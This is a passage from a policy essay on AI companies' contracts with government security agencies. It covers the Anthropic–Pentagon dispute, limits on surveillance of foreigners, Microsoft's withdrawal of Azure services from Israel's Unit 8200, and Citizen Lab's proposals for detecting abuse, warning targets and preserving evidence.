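The government's position rests on the same democratic argument as the case for export controls, that elected officials rather than company executives should make such decisions. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed a brief supporting the government. AFPI holds that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but should not become embedded in military systems while keeping a veto over lawful operations. People who admire Anthropic's limits might feel differently if another lab refused to support an investigation into a violent group whose politics its founder shared.

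This is a good argument for letting the department choose another supplier, but a much weaker one for punishing a company that openly declined and offered to help with the transition, as Anthropic did.

Allison-Hope and Levine (2026), in *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of ‘All Lawful Use’*, object that domestic law can itself permit human rights violations. For example, the United States has no general federal privacy law, and some of its surveillance powers sweep in Americans' messages without a warrant. Allison-Hope and Levine add that governments may ignore their own laws, and that a lab which accepts "all lawful use" from the US government will find it harder to resist the same demand from other governments.

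A lab could answer that it trusts American law more than, say, Emirati law. That may well be justified, but the lab would then be judging legal systems, and lawfulness would no longer be its only standard. Allison-Hope and Levine would instead use international human rights law. Its advantage is that it applies to every state, but someone still has to interpret it, and the government's objection to unelected executives applies to that interpretation too.

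The issue is spreading beyond the military. Allison-Hope and Levine report that the General Services Administration, which manages much of the federal government's purchasing, has drafted rules that would give civilian agencies an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". A lab with such a contract could not withdraw access if an agency began lawfully using its system to monitor protesters.

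Congress could settle some of this. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, describes a bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin that would ban the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance, and one from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand that would restrict its use for domestic surveillance. Limits set by Congress would address the complaint that companies are making public policy.

### Protection for Americans only

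Anthropic's refusal covered mass surveillance of Americans but not of anyone else. Irion (2026), in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, points out that US law already gives foreigners abroad much weaker protection. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and Executive Order 12333 authorise intercepting their communications. A lab that limits only domestic surveillance therefore adds protection for the people who already had the most. Irion doubts that contracts can solve the problem and calls for binding international rules, with equal safeguards for Europeans' data in the meantime.

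There are reasons to treat surveillance at home differently from surveillance abroad: a government that can watch all its own voters can entrench itself in power, and most countries need some foreign intelligence to protect themselves. Americans also have much to fear from surveillance at home. The ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, warned the appeals court about how much data the Department of War and other agencies already collect and the dangers of applying AI to it.

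But a lab that offered the same rule to every government would leave exiles unprotected, much as OpenAI's definition of mass domestic surveillance does. The need for foreign intelligence might justify reading a foreign general's messages, but not following a journalist because of an article.

*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, by a former Google DeepMind employee, proposes standards for military, intelligence and police agencies in the United States and abroad. Agencies could not use a lab's AI to turn bulk data, whether bought or intercepted, into profiles of people they had not already identified as suspects based on specific facts. No one of any nationality could be targeted solely because of their ethnicity, religion or political expression. Humans would need to have real control over each decision to use force.

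The framework still protects some people more than others. Profiling an American citizen or permanent resident, or anyone on US soil, would require an order from a US federal judge. An Emirati exile in Chicago would be well protected against the Emirati security services, while one in Berlin would have only the general rules. The word "solely" also leaves a gap, because an agency that dislikes someone's politics could cite a vague suspicion of extremism as well. Requiring the same kind of independent court order wherever the target lives would be fairer, although few intelligence agencies would accept it.

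Its enforcement provisions are deliberately modest. A seven-person body inside the company would review contracts but could not block them. An annual report to AI staff would include the number of times the chief executive had overridden the body's findings. Work that raised profiling or targeting questions would have to run in the cloud, where the company could monitor and suspend it. If a government insisted on "all lawful use", the company would ask for the legal memoranda explaining why each intended use was lawful. This request would be useful with any state, because a government that cannot explain its legal authority to a supplier may have little authority for the use.

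### Whether democracies deserve different treatment

Supporters of treating allies and the home government differently can point to the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic sued its own government, won one case and continued the other, while newspapers covered the dispute and legislators proposed new limits. A company in Abu Dhabi could hardly have done the same. A lab can reasonably impose fewer conditions where courts, elections and the press can stop an abuse.

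These protections work best for people who know the government has harmed them and have the means to fight back. Anthropic knew what had happened and had billions of dollars at stake. Someone under secret surveillance usually does not know about it and so cannot sue. Foreigners abroad have even less recourse, because they cannot vote in American elections and generally cannot rely on the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches.

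American agencies also have records that a lab would take seriously in another country. A court opinion released in 2023 revealed that FBI staff had improperly searched a foreign-intelligence database for 133 people arrested around the 2020 protests and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Oversight did eventually work, since a court criticised the searches, the FBI changed its procedures and Congress tightened the rules in 2024. But the public didn't learn about the protest searches for about three years.

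Democracies can also help other governments reach their exiles. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan report an allegation by the Iranian American Legal Defense Fund that US immigration authorities let Iranian consular staff visit detained asylum seekers and press them to go home. They also describe a Russian dissident who was arrested promptly in Russia after the United States deported him or her. They acknowledge that democracies rarely, if ever, directly help foreign security services pursue critics, but the result for a deported dissident may be similar. A lab that asked about transnational repression only when the customer was a foreign government would miss these cases.

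Treating governments consistently means asking them the same questions and accepting that the answers may differ. OpenAI's eligibility test, which weighs a partner's rights record and oversight alongside its strategic alignment, moves toward this if the company applies it as strictly to the US government as to the UAE's. An FBI team that investigates fraud under a judge's supervision could pass, but one that wanted to sort protesters by their opinions should fail. An Emirati security service that wanted to sort protesters this way should fail for the same reason. It would also find it harder to pass for fraud work, because no independent court could check what else it did with the model.

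## What a lab should do once abuse is found

In 2025, Microsoft withdrew services from an Israeli intelligence unit over surveillance, the best-documented case of a large technology company cutting off a government customer for that reason. Microsoft was selling cloud storage and AI services, not access to its own frontier model. But like a lab, it had to investigate an accusation against a customer whose data it had promised not to read.

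### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the reporters spoke to 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources, and the Guardian obtained leaked company documents.

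The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of people it had classed as suspects. With Azure, it could record almost everyone in Gaza and the West Bank and look for reasons to suspect them afterwards. One officer said that when the army wanted to arrest someone without good grounds, it found "the excuse" in the archive. Other sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza, and several said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

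Leaked documents suggest that Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, puts Unit 8200's intercepted calls at about 8,000 terabytes, but +972 Magazine says it is impossible to tell how much of the total belonged to the unit.

Microsoft's chief executive met the unit's commander in 2021, and engineers from both sides then built a separate area within Azure for the unit. Microsoft says this work concerned security and that it did not know about the surveillance. An intelligence source doubted that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were unaware of it, because the unit had told them it was running out of space for audio files.

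In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms. The statement came almost three months after an Associated Press investigation and, according to Fortune, appeared to be Microsoft's first public acknowledgement of its deep involvement in the war. Microsoft had interviewed dozens of employees, but IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) concludes that the review failed partly because "those who knew most told the least".

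After the Guardian's August report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. The investigators read Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, without opening the ministry's files. They found evidence of the ministry's storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), told staff on 25 September that the evidence supported parts of the Guardian's report and that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services.

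Much of the relationship continued. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, its final account, states that the company still provides the ministry with software, professional services, cloud services and AI, including translation. It also still helps defend Israel against cyberattacks. According to IHRB, Amnesty International welcomed the withdrawal but asked Microsoft to examine all its Israeli contracts.

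In May 2026 the head of Microsoft Israel left after the company investigated whether the subsidiary had been open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that several managers in the subsidiary's governance department also left and that Microsoft France took over management of Microsoft Israel. Microsoft and the ministry reportedly wanted to renew their contract on a smaller scale at the end of the year.

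In its final summary, Microsoft promises stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, periodic reviews of sensitive projects and an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. It had promised to publish the review's factual findings, but the summary does not specify which of the Guardian's allegations the evidence supported. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* points out that nobody examined the contents of the data and that the summary omits the staff departures.

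On 7 December 2026, two campaign groups asked the Dutch data-protection authority to investigate Microsoft's hosting of Al Munasseq, an Israeli military app that Palestinians use to apply for permits to travel, work or get medical treatment. *Microsoft Hosts Israeli App Used to Enforce Apartheid Against Palestinians* (2026), published by the British left-wing outlet Novara Media, reports that whistleblowers and a technical analysis by Amnesty linked the app to Microsoft's European servers. Israel says using the app is voluntary. Microsoft says it will investigate and answer regulators' questions.

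### What made withdrawal possible

Microsoft could act because its standard terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. But the company's terms already bound the ministry in May, when the first review found no breach. The difference in August was detailed evidence from outside the company. Smith thanked the Guardian for information that Microsoft could not have obtained without breaking its privacy commitments.

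IHRB credits outside journalism for the decision, not criticism from staff. The two are hard to separate, because the journalists relied on insiders and leaked documents. Employees had also protested for months and once occupied Smith's office, while 60 investors had asked Microsoft to review how it monitored customers. The location of the servers probably also influenced the decision. Globes reports that the company feared legal trouble in Europe, and Israel's own justice ministry had warned in 2022 that foreign courts might restrict such services.

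A lab can investigate in much the same way, even if a customer has zero data retention. Invoices, traffic volumes and engineers' messages may show that a supposed translation project has become something else. The lab should give staff a way to report concerns to people outside the sales team and the local office. For security agencies, the contract should also let an independent reviewer inspect the content after a credible allegation. Microsoft's refusal to look at customers' content protects newspapers and hospitals as well as armies, so this exception should be narrow and agreed in advance.

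The lab should give the customer a chance to show that its use was permitted, as Microsoft did with the Israeli ministry. If the evidence is credible and the possible harm severe, the lab can suspend the service first and hear the customer afterwards. It need not cut off other agencies, such as a public hospital, for abuse by the police, unless the police can use those agencies' accounts.

If a lab withdraws access, the abuse may only move to another provider. Microsoft's summary cites press reports that the ministry apparently planned to transfer the data to a competing cloud. Globes reported estimates that Israeli defence units had moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google by May 2026, under contracts that are believed to be hard for either company to cancel. A lab should not sign such a contract with a security agency. The customer also keeps whatever a model has already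 produced for it, as with Mali's Lakana 360.

### The Citizen Lab proposals

In *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, Citizen Lab researchers Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) drew on the cases in Anthropic's threat report to propose what labs should do beyond closing accounts. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) summarises the three areas of their proposals as disclosure and notification, detection and refusal, and evidence preservation.

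The fuller Chinese edition of that summary, *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), calls on labs to treat transnational repression as a threat category separate from domestic surveillance and influence operations. It praises the detail in Anthropic's report. It also suggests that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI probably encounter similar operations, but outsiders cannot assess this without standardised reporting.

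Labs could publish their threat reports in a common format that lists the number of accounts, the suspected state, the type of target, the lab's confidence and whether anyone warned the targets. Outsiders could then compare labs and notice if one never reported a case involving a major customer.

Pundyk and colleagues advise labs to detect abuse by looking for combinations of activities, not just obviously repressive words. An account used to monitor a diaspora community might belong to a charity. If it is also used to locate members, infer their politics and look for personal weaknesses, its activity resembles the operation that tried to recruit informants in Syria.

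This approach depends on records of past requests, and it would still flag some innocent users. A refugee charity may map a community, locate families and record who is short of money, so a match should lead to human review before any ban.

The Chinese summary found no public response to the article from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI by 8 November.

### Warning the people targeted

Phone and messaging companies already warn victims of spyware. Apple sends them an email and a message and shows a notice when they sign in. It does not name the attacker or explain what triggered the alert, since that could help attackers avoid detection. Google has warned users about government-backed attacks since 2012, and it sends the warnings in batches so that attackers cannot work out how it detected them. In 2019 WhatsApp notified about 1,400 people whom NSO's customers had targeted with Pegasus,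 and Citizen Lab helped WhatsApp identify the journalists and activists among them. In 2025 WhatsApp warned about 90 people targeted with spyware from another vendor, Paragon.

These companies were contacting their own users, but an AI lab learns about the people targeted from someone else's prompts and may have only a name or nickname to identify them by.

| Person in the operator's files | How a lab might reach them | Main difficulty |
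|---|---|---|
| Member of parliament or well-known journalist | Through their office or employer | Few, if the lab can prove who it is |
| Exile with a public social media account | Through a rights group they trust | The operator may be reading their messages |
| Critic still inside the country | Through a group in exile, if at all | A warning from a foreign company could put them in danger |
| Someone known only by a nickname or phone number | Through a notice to the whole community | The lab would have to investigate the person to find out who they are |

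Labs should not try to identify the people in the last row, because that would repeat the operator's work. Pundyk and colleagues suggest community-level notices in a language and format that community members can use. For example, after finding that a Chinese state security bureau had researched venues for Uyghur events in Turkey, a lab could ask Uyghur organisations to tell their members which kinds of venue the bureau had looked up and when.

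Warning the people targeted may alert the operator, but so does a ban. The lab can therefore finish tracing connected accounts, close them all and send the warnings soon afterwards. If someone is in immediate danger, it should warn them at once. When the bureau asked for the route of a march in Vancouver, the organisers needed a warning before the march.

Warnings can also do harm if they are vague, because a message that only says a government is watching could frighten someone into giving up their advocacy. A useful notice would explain what kind of information the operator sought, how confident the lab is in its findings and where to get help. Rights groups that already run digital security helplines could deliver the notice, but labs should pay for the extra work.

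A lab should tell the target about the abuse even if it has already told the authorities or other companies. Anthropic says that it shares information with industry partners and authorities where appropriate, and OpenAI has passed tips about repeat offenders to Anthropic. This helps to stop the operator, but it does not ensure that the target finds out, and in some countries the authorities are the operator.

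OpenAI has named some targets in its public reports, including Hui Bo, and naming them made parts of its account easier to check. The ten citizens in the Chinese police student's guidance may still live within reach of the same police, so a lab should not publish their names.

### Preserving evidence

A lab that bans an account and then deletes the account's records may destroy the only proof of what the operator did. Keeping records for only thirty days is too short for a court case. WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019, and a jury did not award damages until May 2025. The judge later reduced the award to about $4 million but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users.

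Citizen Lab reports that Anstis and Michaelsen identified legal immunity, limits on courts' jurisdiction and geopolitical interests as obstacles to justice for victims of transnational repression. Evidence may therefore be more useful against contractors than against states. American courts, for example, rejected NSO's argument that it shared its government clients' immunity.

When a lab confirms abuse, it could make a sealed copy of the prompts, answers, uploaded files, payment records and login data. As with audit logs, an outside body could hold a digital fingerprint of the copy. Only a few people should be able to open it, and the lab should set a date to review whether it still needs the copy. Keeping the copy is a serious risk because it contains the same dossiers that endangered people.

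Governments may demand such records. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) describes discussions at the Global Network Initiative about the prompts, conversation histories and inferences about users that AI companies may hold. The police can also ask a company to identify whoever entered a particular prompt.

In an American child safety case, investigators requested the identity of a ChatGPT user based on prompts the user had shared with an undercover officer. Abdalla considers the request appropriate and narrow. But another government could ask who had used a chatbot to plan a protest. A company can hand over only what it has kept and can link to a user. A lab should therefore preserve evidence about confirmed operators without storing everyone's conversations for years, and keep the targets' names in a separate encrypted file.

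### Secrecy and outside checks

OpenAI and Anthropic periodically publish figures on government requests for user data, and the Global Network Initiative is preparing a report on how governments obtain data from generative AI services. Labs could also disclose which governments are their customers, in a public register that lists each agency, the product it uses, how it gets access and any exceptions to the usage policy. Unit 8200's project was under way for more than three years before the public heard of it, and a register would have let Palestinian rights groups ask about it much sooner.

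A lab could publish most cases of abuse within six months and have an outside reviewer approve any longer delay. Labs have reasons to keep some information secret. Details of a classified system could help an enemy, though revealing that an interior ministry pays for a chatbot rarely would. Publishing during an investigation could tip off a suspect, but this is a weak reason for silence once the lab has banned the customer. A contract may require confidentiality, but labs can negotiate that term before they sign.

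The reviewer would need more independence than Covington had. Microsoft chose the firm, decided that it could not read the customer's data, and wrote the public summary itself. A lab could instead let rights groups help choose the reviewer, who would write and publish the conclusions and explain any gaps. Some governments would refuse to buy on these terms, which would be useful information about an agency with a record of targeting critics.
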